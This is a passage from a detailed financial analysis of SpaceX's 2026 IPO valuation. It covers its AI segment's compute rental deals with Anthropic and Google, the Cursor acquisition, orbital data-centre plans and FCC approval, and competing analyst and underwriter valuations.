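| Justify the IPO valuation | $1.77 trillion | $59 billion | $196 billion | 0.7% |
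| Earn IPO buyers 10% a year for ten years | $4.58 trillion | $153 billion | $509 billion | 1.8% |

$509 billion is 27 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue and more than Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in that year. It is only 1.8% of the total addressable market (TAM) because the TAM is so large. Without enterprise applications, the TAM would be $5.8 trillion, and SpaceX would need almost 9% of it.

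SpaceX carries most of what reaches orbit, but its Space segment's revenue is only about 1% of the segment's $370 billion total addressable market (TAM). Most of that $370 billion must be spending on things SpaceX doesn't sell. An investor therefore can't assume that a company will collect much of its TAM, even if it dominates its own business.

If the AI figure does count wages, it probably overstates what AI suppliers could earn. Suppose an office job pays $80,000 a year and an AI system can do it for $2,000 of computing. Competition between suppliers would push the price towards $2,000, and SpaceX itself plans to compete by making tokens cheaper. Customers would keep most of the savings, so the market for AI would be far smaller than the wages it replaced.

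Other forecasts are much lower. The research firm Gartner expects data centre owners to need $8.5 trillion through 2030 and to see at most $3.6 trillion in AI-linked revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX's AI TAM for a single year is seven times that revenue, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and any other AI seller could claim the same TAM, so it is hardly evidence about SpaceX in particular.

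### Renting computers to Anthropic and Google

Most of the AI segment's growth in 2026 came from infrastructure. SpaceX owns two large groups of data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, which together had about one gigawatt of computing power in March. In May it began renting some of that capacity to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. In June it signed a similar contract with Google.

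The chips in these data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform most of the computation needed to train and run AI models. The prospectus of 3 June gives the Anthropic terms. SpaceX disclosed the Google contract two days later in a separate filing. The financial newsletter capefearadvisors (2026) quotes that filing in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
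| Signed | May 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Period at the full fee | July 2026 to May 2029 | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Nvidia GPUs | about 325,000 | about 110,000 |
| Monthly fee per GPU | about $3,850 | about $8,360 |
| Exit for either side | 90 days' notice after the first three months | 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 |

Both customers paid a reduced fee while SpaceX brought the capacity online. If SpaceX missed its 30 September deadline for supplying the chips, Google could also cancel after a one-month grace period or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee.

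Google pays more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic. SpaceX describes both sets only as Nvidia GPUs, so the higher price could reflect newer chips, a tighter market by the time of Google's deal a month later, or both.

At the full fees, Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year and Google $11 billion. The combined $26 billion is 1.4 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue and eight times the AI segment's revenue that year. Adding it to SpaceX's 2025 revenue would cut the price-to-sales ratio at the IPO from about 95 to 39. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the two deals might help explain how SpaceX could justify its valuation, since orbital data centres and a Mars colony were probably years away.

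The contracts guarantee much less than that. They would bring in roughly $75 billion over their full terms, but capefearadvisors estimated that the customers had firmly committed to pay at most about $9 billion. That estimate assumes Anthropic could give notice from the day it signed. Under the terms in the June prospectus, either side had to wait three months before giving notice, which committed Anthropic to about six months of fees, or at most $7.5 billion. Google's minimum, if SpaceX delivered on time, was also about six months of fees, or $5.5 billion, bringing the total to about $13 billion.

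SpaceX's accounts support the higher figure. The cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter were worth $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE. The rest may come from smaller customers such as Reflection AI, an AI company that ICT Business names alongside Anthropic and Google. The firm commitments were less than a fifth of the headline total.

Neither side seems to have wanted a long commitment. Musk wrote on 28 May that SpaceX had asked for the short notice period and might need the computers back if capacity became very scarce. Google called its contract a short-term bridge, according to The Dallas Express. The customers may well stay for years if AI computing remains scarce, but investors can't count on the contracts lasting until 2029.

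SpaceX also depends heavily on one customer. "Customer B" in its accounts, which The Next Web takes to be Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue in the second quarter. That is about $1.5 billion, nearly all of the $1.6 billion from the new cloud agreements. At the full fee, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the third quarter, about a quarter of SpaceX's revenue.

### Rent and the value of an AI company

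Investors usually pay less for a dollar of computer rent than for a dollar of revenue from a successful AI model. A company that rents out twice as many computers has to buy twice as many, whereas a model developer can sell the same model to another million users and pay only for the extra computing. Chips also lose value quickly, and any company with enough money and electricity can buy the same ones from Nvidia. A tenant that can cancel on 90 days' notice can move to a cheaper competitor.

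At 2026 prices, though, SpaceX's rental business looks very profitable. The AI segment spent $26.5 billion on capital equipment from 2023 to March 2026 to reach one gigawatt, and another $15.8 billion in the second quarter while it added 0.4 gigawatts. That is roughly $26 billion to $40 billion a gigawatt. capefearadvisors estimates that the 110,000 GPUs Google rents use about a fifth of a gigawatt, which would put their cost at about $5 billion to $8 billion. Google's full fee would repay that in six to nine months, before the cost of electricity and staff. The estimate is crude, since the spending includes unfinished buildings and may leave out leased equipment, but the business would still look profitable if the equipment cost much more than this.

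A company that rents out data centres also earns money whichever AI company wins, while Grok has to compete with models from companies that are ahead of it. So revenue from Grok could be worth less, dollar for dollar, than rent from Anthropic.

A lower multiple still seems right for the rent because such high returns attract competitors. If the two contracts brought in their full $26 billion a year, they would add $130 billion, or 7% of the IPO valuation, at 5 times revenue. At 20 times revenue, which is generous for rent that the customer can cancel, they would add $520 billion, or 29%.

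SpaceX calls this a "dual monetization strategy", because it can use its computers for Grok or rent them out, but it can't do both with the same chip at once. An investor who counts the rent to 2029 and also assumes Grok will grow by taking back that capacity is counting the same computers twice.

SpaceX disclosed the Google contract two days after announcing the $135 price, so the contract can't have persuaded investors to accept that price initially. The disclosure did come during the roadshow, though, and Reuters judged in *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) that the deal strengthened the company's AI narrative.

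### The $60 billion purchase of Cursor

Cursor, the maker of AI tools for programmers, gave SpaceX a larger business in enterprise applications, the biggest part of the TAM.

In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and received an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX had not bought Cursor, it would have owed $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. SpaceX decided in the second quarter to buy Cursor and completed the purchase in the third.

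SpaceX mainly wanted Cursor's data and customers. Developers who use Cursor produce a record of what they asked for, what the AI wrote and what they changed. Code is unusually good training material because a computer can check whether it works. SpaceX expects this record to improve Grok, which it can also offer to developers who already use Cursor every day.

But those developers may prefer other models. Cursor became popular partly by letting users choose among models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell competing coding tools. If SpaceX pushed Grok too hard, it could damage the business it paid $60 billion for.

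### Results to September 2026

IPO buyers had seen the AI segment's results only up to March, when it was still losing $3 for every dollar it took in. In the third quarter, SpaceX renamed the segment "Super Intelligence".

| | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $2.9 billion | –$4.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2024 | about $2.6 billion | –$1.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
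| 2025 | $3.2 billion | –$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $0.8 billion | –$2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.6 billion | –$1.3 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6 billion | about +$0.4 billion (estimate) | $16.4 billion |

AI's third-quarter operating result is an estimate from the group's accounts. SpaceX had operating income of $2.79 billion that quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Connectivity earned $2.37 billion of it, which leaves $0.42 billion for Space and AI together. Space revenue had nearly doubled since the second quarter, to $1.77 billion, which probably brought that segment close to breaking even. If so, AI made a profit of around $0.4 billion, or more if Space lost money.

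Advertising on X brought in $538 million of the third-quarter revenue. The other $7.02 billion came from what SpaceX calls solutions and infrastructure, which combines computer rental, Cursor, Grok and other services. Anthropic's full fee would account for slightly more than half of that amount. SpaceX attributes the growth mainly to new agreements to rent out computers, to Cursor, which it bought, and to wider use of Grok.

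The profit will be hard to sustain at this rate of investment. SpaceX spent $40 billion on capital equipment for AI in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as much as in all of 2025. If the equipment lasts five years on average, that spending alone will add $8 billion a year to the segment's costs, and many of the new computers were probably not yet in use by September. Peers pointed out in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that the whole company burned $16 billion in cash in the second quarter, on revenue of $7.8 billion.

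Analysts had expected far less spending. Before the August results, their average forecast for SpaceX's 2026 capital spending was $48.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). By October it was about $70 billion, with $197 billion forecast for 2028. Gerut also cites a forecast that SpaceX's debt will grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The $50.7 billion matches the company's total liabilities at the end of 2025, which include unpaid bills and customers' advance payments, so it overstates the company's borrowing.

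Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argues that the AI boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology industry to pay for AI. SpaceX doesn't disclose how much of the segment's revenue comes from such businesses. Its two largest known computing customers are AI companies, whose ability to pay rent depends on their own customers and investors.

### A hundred gigawatts a year in orbit

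SpaceX wants to move much of this computing into space. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, for permission to launch up to one million data-centre satellites, about a hundred times as many as Starlink had. SpaceX later named the constellation Starmind.

Each satellite would carry AI chips and draw power from solar panels. In orbits that follow the line between day and night, a satellite has nearly constant sunlight. The satellites would need no grid connection and no water for cooling. Lasers would link them to the Starlink network, which would pass their results to the ground.

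SpaceX aims to launch 100 gigawatts of computing power a year, about 70 times its total capacity on the ground in June 2026. It assumes each tonne of satellite can carry more than 100 kilowatts.

100 gigawatts ÷ 100 kilowatts per tonne = 1 million tonnes a year

SpaceX put 2,213 tonnes into orbit in 2025, in 170 launches. If a Starship carried 100 tonnes, reaching the goal would take 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. Even the daily flights Musk predicted in August would launch less than 4 gigawatts a year.

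The plan also needs a very large supply of chips. In March SpaceX announced Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla that Intel joined in April. Its long-term goal is to make a terawatt of computing hardware a year, ten times what the orbital plan requires. When SpaceX published its terms in June, the partners had agreed on a general framework but not on any specific project, schedule or budget.

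In the opening pages of the prospectus, SpaceX claims to have "already solved the hardest part" of developing the satellites. It is much more cautious in the risk factors, where it warns that orbital computing may never be commercially viable and that the timing of the 100-gigawatt goal may be impossible to determine. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they don't prove that managers have private doubts. One unusually specific warning is that the satellites need a fully reusable Starship to make economic sense at scale. Without it, SpaceX could launch only early versions, more slowly and at a higher cost.

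### Would it be cheaper than a data centre on the ground?

Data centres in orbit would get free sunlight, but electricity is only about a tenth of the yearly cost of building and powering one on the ground. A one-gigawatt data centre that runs all year uses about $0.6 billion of electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. SpaceX's first gigawatt on the ground cost $26.5 billion to build, or $5.3 billion a year spread over five years.

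Launch costs can exceed that saving. At 100 kilowatts a tonne, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 10,000 tonnes. A Falcon 9 carries about 17 tonnes to a low orbit, and customers pay an average of $65 million a launch, or $3,800 a kilogram.

| | Cost for one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Five years of electricity on the ground | $3.1 billion |
| Launch at Falcon 9 customer prices | $38 billion |
| Launch at a tenth of that price, the target for Starship | $3.8 billion |

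Even at a third of the customer price, a Falcon launch would cost about four times as much as the electricity it saved. At Starship's target cost, a launch would cost about as much as the electricity. Orbit would then be cheaper only if solar panels, radiators and satellite frames cost less than the buildings, transformers and cooling plants of a data centre on the ground. Nobody has built such satellites in large numbers, so any comparison is a guess.

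The better argument for data centres in orbit is that electricity on Earth may run short. SpaceX says the industry benchmark for opening a new 100-megawatt data centre is about two years. Companies that can't get a grid connection might pay extra for computing in space. SpaceX has less need for orbital computing for now, because it opened the first part of Colossus in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91. Orbit would be more useful to SpaceX if it were adding tens of gigawatts a year, because it would then be competing with whole countries for electricity.

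### Heat, weight and broken chips

Critics often object that computers in space would overheat. Space is cold, but it has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, at a rate that depends on the radiator's temperature.

power per square metre = 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

Here 0.9 is the efficiency of a typical radiator surface and T is its temperature in kelvins. At 60 °C (333 K), each side gives off about 630 watts per square metre. A 100-kilowatt satellite would need a radiator of about 80 square metres, or somewhat more to offset heat from the Sun and the Earth, and about 330 square metres of solar panels. These structures are large, but so is SpaceX's design, so cooling doesn't rule out the plan. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the design's size as 70 to 75 metres.

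Weight is a harder problem. Under SpaceX's assumption, the chips, panels, radiator, lasers and frame of a 100-kilowatt satellite must together weigh less than a tonne. One of Nvidia's GB200 server racks draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tonnes. Much of that weight is steel, cabling and cooling equipment that a satellite could omit or replace with something lighter, so the target may be achievable, but only with hardware very different from what data centres use today. If the satellites were twice as heavy, the launch cost per gigawatt would double.

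Radiation can corrupt a chip's calculations or destroy it, and no technician can replace a failed part in orbit. SpaceX plans to test hardware on the ground to weed out chips that would fail early, design other chips for space, and move work from broken satellites to healthy ones. This should work reasonably well for answering users' questions, which many satellites can do separately. Training a large model is harder, because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly, and laser links between satellites carry far less data than the cables inside a building.

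Small demonstrations have shown that the basic idea works. In late 2025 the startup Starcloud trained a small language model on a small satellite, using a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. SpaceX's own evidence comes mainly from Starlink, whose satellites have survived launch and averaged 99.9% uptime. According to EconoTimes, Starship also made its first revenue-generating flight in the third quarter of 2026, carrying 26 Starlink V3 satellites. These results don't show what the full system would cost.

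### The FCC's approval

The FCC approved the constellation on 25 November 2026, less than ten months after SpaceX applied. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that this was the first American licence of its kind, but that the FCC granted only part of the application and deferred the rest. Amazon and Viasat, which compete with Starlink, had opposed the application, as had the American Astronomical Society, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026).

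The astronomers' group said the decision would undermine decades of federal investment in observatories. The Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, had asked the FCC for a thorough review of the effects of launches and of burning up so many old satellites in the atmosphere. If the satellites last five years, as Starlink's do, SpaceX would have to dispose of about 550 a day to keep a million in service. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, according to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. It did not answer the objections themselves.

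Collisions could also damage SpaceX's own investment. Starlink satellites already made more than 1,000 avoidance manoeuvres a day in 2025. SpaceX cites this as evidence that it can run a very large fleet safely, but a hundred times as many satellites would need at least a hundred times as many manoeuvres unless SpaceX spaced them very carefully. The licence allows altitudes of 500 to about 1,000 kilometres, and debris from a collision near the top of that range could stay in orbit for centuries.

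The licence requires SpaceX to launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX hopes to move much faster, but it could launch the first satellite four years after its contracts with Anthropic and Google are due to end and still meet the first deadline.

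## What outside analysts and the underwriters thought SpaceX was worth

SpaceX's biggest plans would make money in the 2030s at the earliest, so anyone who valued the company in June 2026 had to estimate the value of profits about ten years away. By early July, analysts valued a share at anywhere from $63 to $800, mainly because their expectations for the AI business differed widely.

### How a discounted cash flow works

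A share is worth its portion of the cash the company will earn for its owners, discounted for the wait and the risk. Analysts estimate this value with a discounted cash flow (DCF) model. They forecast each year's revenue and multiply it by the operating margin to get operating income, then subtract tax and the necessary investment in rockets, satellites and computers to get free cash flow.

The analyst then converts each year's cash into its value today, using a discount rate, which is the yearly return investors want for the risk. At a rate of 10%, $110 in a year is worth $100 today, and $100 in ten years is worth $39.

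value today = cash flow in year n ÷ (1 + discount rate)ⁿ

Most forecasts stop after about ten years, and a single figure, the terminal value, represents the value of all later cash flows. SpaceX will probably spend more than it earns for several years, so its terminal value can be larger than the whole estimate. To get a value per share, the analyst then adds the company's cash, subtracts its debt and divides by the number of shares.

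### What SpaceX would have to earn in 2035

An investor can also work backwards from a price to the profits that would justify it. *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, a report by Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) for the research firm Morningstar, used a discount rate of 9.3%. For a buyer to earn that return from the IPO to the end of 2035, the company's value must grow by 9.3% a year for nine and a half years. This example assumes that investors will then pay 25 times profit after tax, that the tax rate is 25% and that SpaceX's operating margin is 30%.

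$1.77 trillion × 1.093^9.5 = $4.12 trillion
$4.12 trillion ÷ 25 = $165 billion of profit after tax
$165 billion ÷ 0.75 = $220 billion of operating income
$220 billion ÷ 0.30 = about $730 billion of revenue

That is 39 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue, and reaching it would require revenue to grow 44% a year for ten years. Changing one assumption changes the answer a lot.

| Change | Operating income in 2035 | Revenue in 2035 |
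|---|---|---|
| None | $220 billion | $730 billion |
| Operating margin of 45% | $220 billion | $490 billion |
| Operating margin of 20% | $220 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Discount rate of 8.4% | $200 billion | $680 billion |
| Discount rate of 12% | $280 billion | $920 billion |
| 40 times profit after tax | $140 billion | $460 billion |

The margin and the final multiple affect the valuation more than the discount rate does, at least within the range analysts used for SpaceX. A final multiple of 40 is generous because investors in 2035 would pay it only if they still expected fast growth from a company with revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

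The example leaves out new shares. The fullest share count is about 11% higher than the headline count, so revenue would also have to be 11% higher, or about $810 billion, for IPO buyers to get the same return per share.

Owens and colleagues ran a similar ten-year calculation, starting from a value of $1.75 trillion. Assuming a valuation of 25 times profit, they got operating income of $227 billion, 60 times what Starlink and launch together earned in 2025.

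### Damodaran's $1.3 trillion and Morningstar's $830 billion

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for publishing his valuations of companies, valued SpaceX twice. His *To Trillion(s) and Beyond* used leaked figures and valued the business at $1.22 trillion. *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation*, published in early June after the prospectus, arrived at the same figure. Adding the IPO proceeds brought the value of the shares to about $1.3 trillion, or roughly $100 each.

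He forecast each business separately for 2036. The table combines the two posts, on the assumption that he did not change the last line, which covers businesses SpaceX has yet to enter.

| Business | Revenue in 2036 | Operating margin | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | $70 billion | 45% | $32 billion |
| Starlink | $120 billion | 60% | $72 billion |
| AI | $160 billion | 25% | $40 billion |
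| New businesses | $50 billion | 30% | $15 billion |
| Total | $400 billion | 40% | $159 billion |

The launch figure is 70% of a $100 billion market, and the Starlink figure is 75% of a $160 billion market for satellite internet. These are optimistic numbers. Starlink's operating margin was 39% in 2025, and if it stayed there, the company's total operating income in 2036 would be 16% lower.

The prospectus changed his view of SpaceX's AI business but hardly changed his valuation. He doubled his AI revenue target from $80 billion because the Cursor deal suggested that SpaceX wanted business customers. But he also roughly halved the margin, since competition and computing costs were already reducing it. His forecast of AI profit in 2036 therefore stayed about the same, but SpaceX would have to invest more to earn it.

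capefearadvisors objected that Damodaran's model gives SpaceX no chance of failing, even though it needs to raise a lot of capital before most of the profits arrive. That's a fair point, but a small one. By the newsletter's own arithmetic, each percentage point of failure risk would take $6.1 billion off the value of the business. A 10% risk would lower it by 5%.

Morningstar's estimate was much lower, at $63 a share, which Owens and colleagues put at about $830 billion for the whole company. Press reports often give $780 billion, which is probably the same $63 multiplied by the number of shares before the IPO. The analysts valued Starlink and launch at about $40 a share and the company's cash, less debt, at $6 a share. They valued AI using three scenarios that depend on data centres in orbit.

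| Scenario | Probability | AI revenue in 2035 | Value of AI | Value of a SpaceX share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Go | 43% | $8 billion | –$82 billion | $41 |
| MVP | 50% | $75 billion | $284 billion | $70 |
| Moonshot | 7% | $253 billion | $1.37 trillion | $154 |
| Weighted average | | $59 billion | $203 billion | $63 |

In the No Go scenario, SpaceX spends tens of billions of dollars on orbital computing and gives up around 2028. In MVP, short for "minimum viable product", orbital data centres work well enough to supply about 4% of the world's AI computing outside China and Russia. In Moonshot, orbital data centres are cheaper than those on the ground and supply a fifth of that computing by 2040, which makes SpaceX worth $1.97 trillion.

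The probabilities are judgements, and nobody can check a figure like 7%. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If Moonshot and MVP were equally likely and No Go impossible, the shares would be worth $112. Owens and colleagues calculate that an investor would have to give Moonshot a 77% chance and MVP the remaining 23% to value the shares at $135.

Damodaran and Morningstar differ mainly in their forecasts. Damodaran projects AI revenue for 2036 that is almost three times Morningstar's weighted average for 2035. He also expects about $104 billion of operating income from launch and Starlink, while Morningstar expects roughly $61 billion. He uses a lower discount rate, 8.37%, reasoning that diversified investors can spread much of the risk specific to SpaceX, but this adds only about 9% to the present value of a sum received in ten years.

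A weakness of Morningstar's approach is that nearly all of the AI segment's long-term value depends on computing in orbit. In the No Go scenario, the segment's revenue peaks at under $23 billion in 2028 and then shrinks, so the model largely excludes the possibility that SpaceX builds a very large computing business on the ground.

### How much to pay for Starlink's growth

PitchBook, a data firm owned by Morningstar, was far more positive. In March, its *SpaceX Initiation Report* (Granda, 2026) valued SpaceX at $1.4 trillion without xAI. Granda counted nothing for data centres in orbit or a Moon base, and forecast revenue of $150 billion and EBITDA of $95 billion in 2040. Direct phone service would supply $42 billion of that revenue, from 1.1 billion users.

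Those forecasts alone don't lead to a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At 9.3% a year, $1.4 trillion in March 2026 grows to $5.2 trillion by the end of 2040, or 55 times that year's EBITDA. Cash that SpaceX earned before then would lower the multiple, but it would still be very high for a company whose fastest growth was over.

Granda reached the higher value by comparing SpaceX with other companies. The method divides a company's enterprise value by its sales, and then by its expected growth rate, so a fast-growing company can have a high price without having a high ratio. For example, a company valued at 10 times sales and expected to grow 20% a year has a ratio of 0.5. The analyst then applies the ratios of similar companies to SpaceX.

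The result depends heavily on which of those companies SpaceX most resembles. *SpaceX Update* (Granda, 2026), published five days after the listing, values launch and Starlink at about $1.5 trillion because it places them at the 90th percentile of their peers. At the median they would be worth $482 billion, close to Morningstar's figure of about $526 billion for the same businesses. Morningstar had drawn on PitchBook's research for its forecasts. Most of the trillion-dollar gap between Morningstar and its sister company PitchBook comes from the choice of percentile.

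Granda chose a high multiple because Starlink's EBITDA was 63% of its revenue in 2025, a better margin than at any telecom or satellite company he follows. But the companies at the 90th percentile are the ones most fashionable with investors, and if their shares are overpriced, the multiple is too high. Without the adjustment for growth, his median valuation for all of SpaceX, including AI, falls to $289 billion.

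By then the shares had risen above $190, and he called the price "full but not unhinged". He also admitted that AI had become the largest business in his 2026 forecast far sooner than he had expected in March.

### The underwriters' revenue forecasts

On 4 June, the first day of the roadshow, banks presented long-term forecasts to potential investors, according to Outlook Business. The public learned of them from leaks. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Goldman Sachs forecast revenue of $474 billion in 2030. A day later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Morgan Stanley expected $330 billion in 2030 and $3.4 trillion in 2040. Evercore ISI, another investment bank, forecast more than $1 trillion in 2031. New Street Research, an independent firm, gave a lower forecast.

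| Forecast | Year | Total revenue | AI | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evercore ISI | 2031 | over $1 trillion | $755 billion | over $245 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 2030 | $474 billion | $322 billion | $152 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | 2030 | $330 billion | $190 billion | $140 billion |
| New Street Research | 2030 | $195 billion | $128 billion | $68 billion |
| Damodaran | 2036 | $400 billion | $160 billion | $240 billion |
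| Morningstar, MVP scenario | 2035 | $178 billion | $75 billion | $103 billion |

Goldman expected more revenue for 2030 than Damodaran expected for 2036. Its total implies growth of 91% a year for five years. It forecast AI revenue of $15.6 billion in 2026 and $34.5 billion in 2027, which then has to more than double every year until 2030. Stocktwits' *SpaceX's AI Revenue Could Eclipse Starlink* puts Goldman's 2030 figure for Starlink at $144 billion, which is 90% of what Damodaran expects the entire satellite internet market to be worth in 2036.

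Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026) quotes the banks' own warnings about the cost of this growth. Morgan Stanley expects capital spending of $300 billion a year by 2031 and no positive free cash flow before 2035, so SpaceX would need about $84 billion of outside money a year from 2027 to 2034. The total, $672 billion, is nearly eight times what the IPO raised. Raising it by selling shares at $135 would increase the share count by 38%. Goldman expects the company to borrow about $270 billion by 2030 and to start generating cash at the end of that year.

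In July, Morgan Stanley slightly lowered its revenue forecasts for SpaceX, to $319 billion for 2030 and $3.3 trillion for 2040, and cautioned that they depend on several unproven technologies (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceX’s $3.3 Trillion Revenue Forecast Depends on Creating New Markets*, 2026).

### The price targets of July

Analysts at the underwriting banks published nothing during the traditional quiet period, the first 25 days after the listing. Most of their reports came out on 7 July. According to *SpaceX stock falls back to earth* (Tully, 2026), 17 of the 23 banks set a price target. The targets ranged from $190 (Stifel) to $800 (Raymond James). The median was $225, which would make SpaceX worth about $3 trillion.

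A price target is a forecast of the share price, usually 12 to 18 months ahead, so it isn't directly comparable with Damodaran's $100 or Morningstar's $63. The median target, discounted at 9.3%, was worth about $200 in July. Even the lowest target was well above both independent estimates.

Goldman's price target was $205 and Morgan Stanley's was $300, although Goldman expected more revenue in 2030. Morgan Stanley's target was probably higher because it expected so much growth after 2030.

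Raymond James's $800 share price target is based on SpaceX's revenue exceeding $5 trillion by 2035, with 94% of it from AI, according to Prof G Media. Financial News (2026) describes it as a 12-month target, while Tully describes it as a target for 2031. Discounted at 9.3% a year, $800 in five years is worth $513 today.

### Copied and conflicted?

Jay Ritter, the finance professor who studies IPOs, told Tully that analysts at different banks seemed strongly influenced by one another's numbers. Nine price targets fell between $200 and $225 and another five between $235 and $250. Ritter said the process "looks pretty mechanical." In his view, nobody can say where an unprofitable company like SpaceX is heading, so analysts add a large percentage to the current price and avoid standing out.

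The banks also had reasons to rate the stock favorably. They had just sold the shares to their own clients for a fee of $500 million, and SpaceX will need hundreds of billions of dollars more. A bank that issued a "sell" rating could lose its part in raising that money, as Axios pointed out. Before the IPO, Damodaran predicted that "buy" ratings would far outnumber the rest and that analysts would justify them with hand-picked comparisons.

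Analysts tend to rate companies favorably, though. According to *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, 63% of ratings on the 3,000 largest American companies are "buy" and 4.2% are "sell". Axios gives 80% and 10% for SpaceX, based on 21 analysts, so its ratings are only somewhat more favorable than usual. The price targets are harder to justify, since they implied an average gain of 58%, compared with 28% for the ten largest companies in the Nasdaq-100.

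Simple copying doesn't explain everything either. The two lead underwriters disagreed by $1 trillion about what SpaceX was worth (Cabili, 2026, *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley split on SpaceX stock by $1 trillion*). Most banks published on the same day, so they couldn't have copied one another's finished reports, though they all knew the share price and had heard similar forecasts during the roadshow.

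The October results allow a better test of Ritter's description, which fits July reasonably well but not October. If analysts just added a fixed percentage to the share price, their targets should have fallen, because the shares closed at $147.79 on 20 October, down from $160 on 6 July. Instead, several rose, and the targets became more spread out.

The evidence for a conflict of interest is stronger. None of the 17 targets was below the market price, while analysts without a role in the sale reached $63, $100 and, at New Street, $165. The one negative report that Financial News found on 7 July came from MoffettNathanson, a research firm. This pattern doesn't prove that any analyst was dishonest, since banks that believed in SpaceX may have been keener to sell its shares. But an investor still has good reason to discount the banks' figures.

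### The sceptics and the supporters

Jim Chanos, a short seller famous for betting against Enron, pointed out that SpaceX's AI business had turned from building leading models to renting out computers. He called renting out computers a commodity business, which stock markets value much lower. Granda, who is friendlier to SpaceX, partly agreed. He thought SpaceX was losing the race to build the best model, and the only lasting advantage he could find in AI infrastructure was owning computers while they are scarce.

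Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the American mortgage crisis, wrote that nothing in the prospectus suggested a value of even $1 trillion. He thought any rise after the IPO would come from hype and the mechanics of trading. Burry gave no valuation of his own in that remark, but Morningstar's detailed valuation supports his view. So does the speed at which the company's valuation had risen, since SpaceX had valued itself at $400 billion less than a year before.

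SpaceX's record on deadlines is another reason for doubt. Granda scored 41 of the company's past commitments that had a clear outcome and found that it met 17% on time. The late ones were late by an average of 2.2 years. In 2015 the company aimed for $30 billion of Starlink revenue by 2025, but it got $11.4 billion. In a DCF with a 9.3% discount rate, the value falls by 16% if all the cash arrives two years late.

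Supporters can cite the same record, since SpaceX eventually delivered 66% of those commitments, including every finished promise on launch vehicles and human spaceflight. Falcon Heavy came five years late, but it flies. Someone who dismissed reusable rockets or a profitable satellite network because they were behind schedule would have missed most of what made the company valuable.

They also think the businesses strengthen one another. Bank of America's analysts said that cheap launches make satellite services possible, and the cash from those services pays for more infrastructure. SpaceX's AI rivals don't have their own rockets, and none of its competitors in the rocket business has Starlink's income. Granda estimated that the rental business could grow to about $60 billion a year in revenue if SpaceX rented out all 1.5 gigawatts it planned to have. Morgan Stanley sees rental as a step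 toward selling complete AI services.

Damodaran thought $135 was too expensive, but he called it lazy to reject SpaceX only because it loses money or costs a high multiple of its revenue. Young companies with large opportunities usually do both. Supporters' favourite precedent is Tesla, which took years to make a profit and had more "sell" than "buy" ratings from analysts as late as 2020, yet its shares rose enormously. Tesla's much smaller size at its IPO weakens the comparison. It was worth less than $2 billion, about a thousandth of SpaceX's $1.77 trillion, and a company already worth that much can't grow a thousandfold.

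On the evidence available in June, the sceptics had the better argument about the price. Supporters were right that SpaceX is an exceptional company, but the $135 share price already reflected that. The price made sense only if the AI business became very large and profitable, and in June it was still making heavy losses.

### Which June assumptions have held up

Nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. In June, Goldman and Morningstar both expected about $16 billion for 2026, and PitchBook expected about $18 billion including X. The AI segment took in $11 billion in the first nine months, so even if fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, the total for the year would be $18.5 billion.

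The forecasts for 2027 look even less accurate. SpaceX expects revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion in the first quarter alone, compared with the roughly $23 billion analysts had expected, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *大行评级｜花旗：上调SpaceX目标价至240美元，重申“买入”评级* (2026). Starlink and launch brought in $7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If they reach $9 billion by the first quarter of 2027, AI would supply at least $24 billion that quarter, as much as Morningstar projected for the whole year in its most optimistic scenario.

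Starlink is also ahead of some forecasts. PitchBook expected it to bring in $14.5 billion of revenue in 2026, and it had brought in $12.8 billion by the end of September. Its operating margin reached about 45% in the third quarter, which makes Damodaran's forecast of 60% in 2036 look more reachable.

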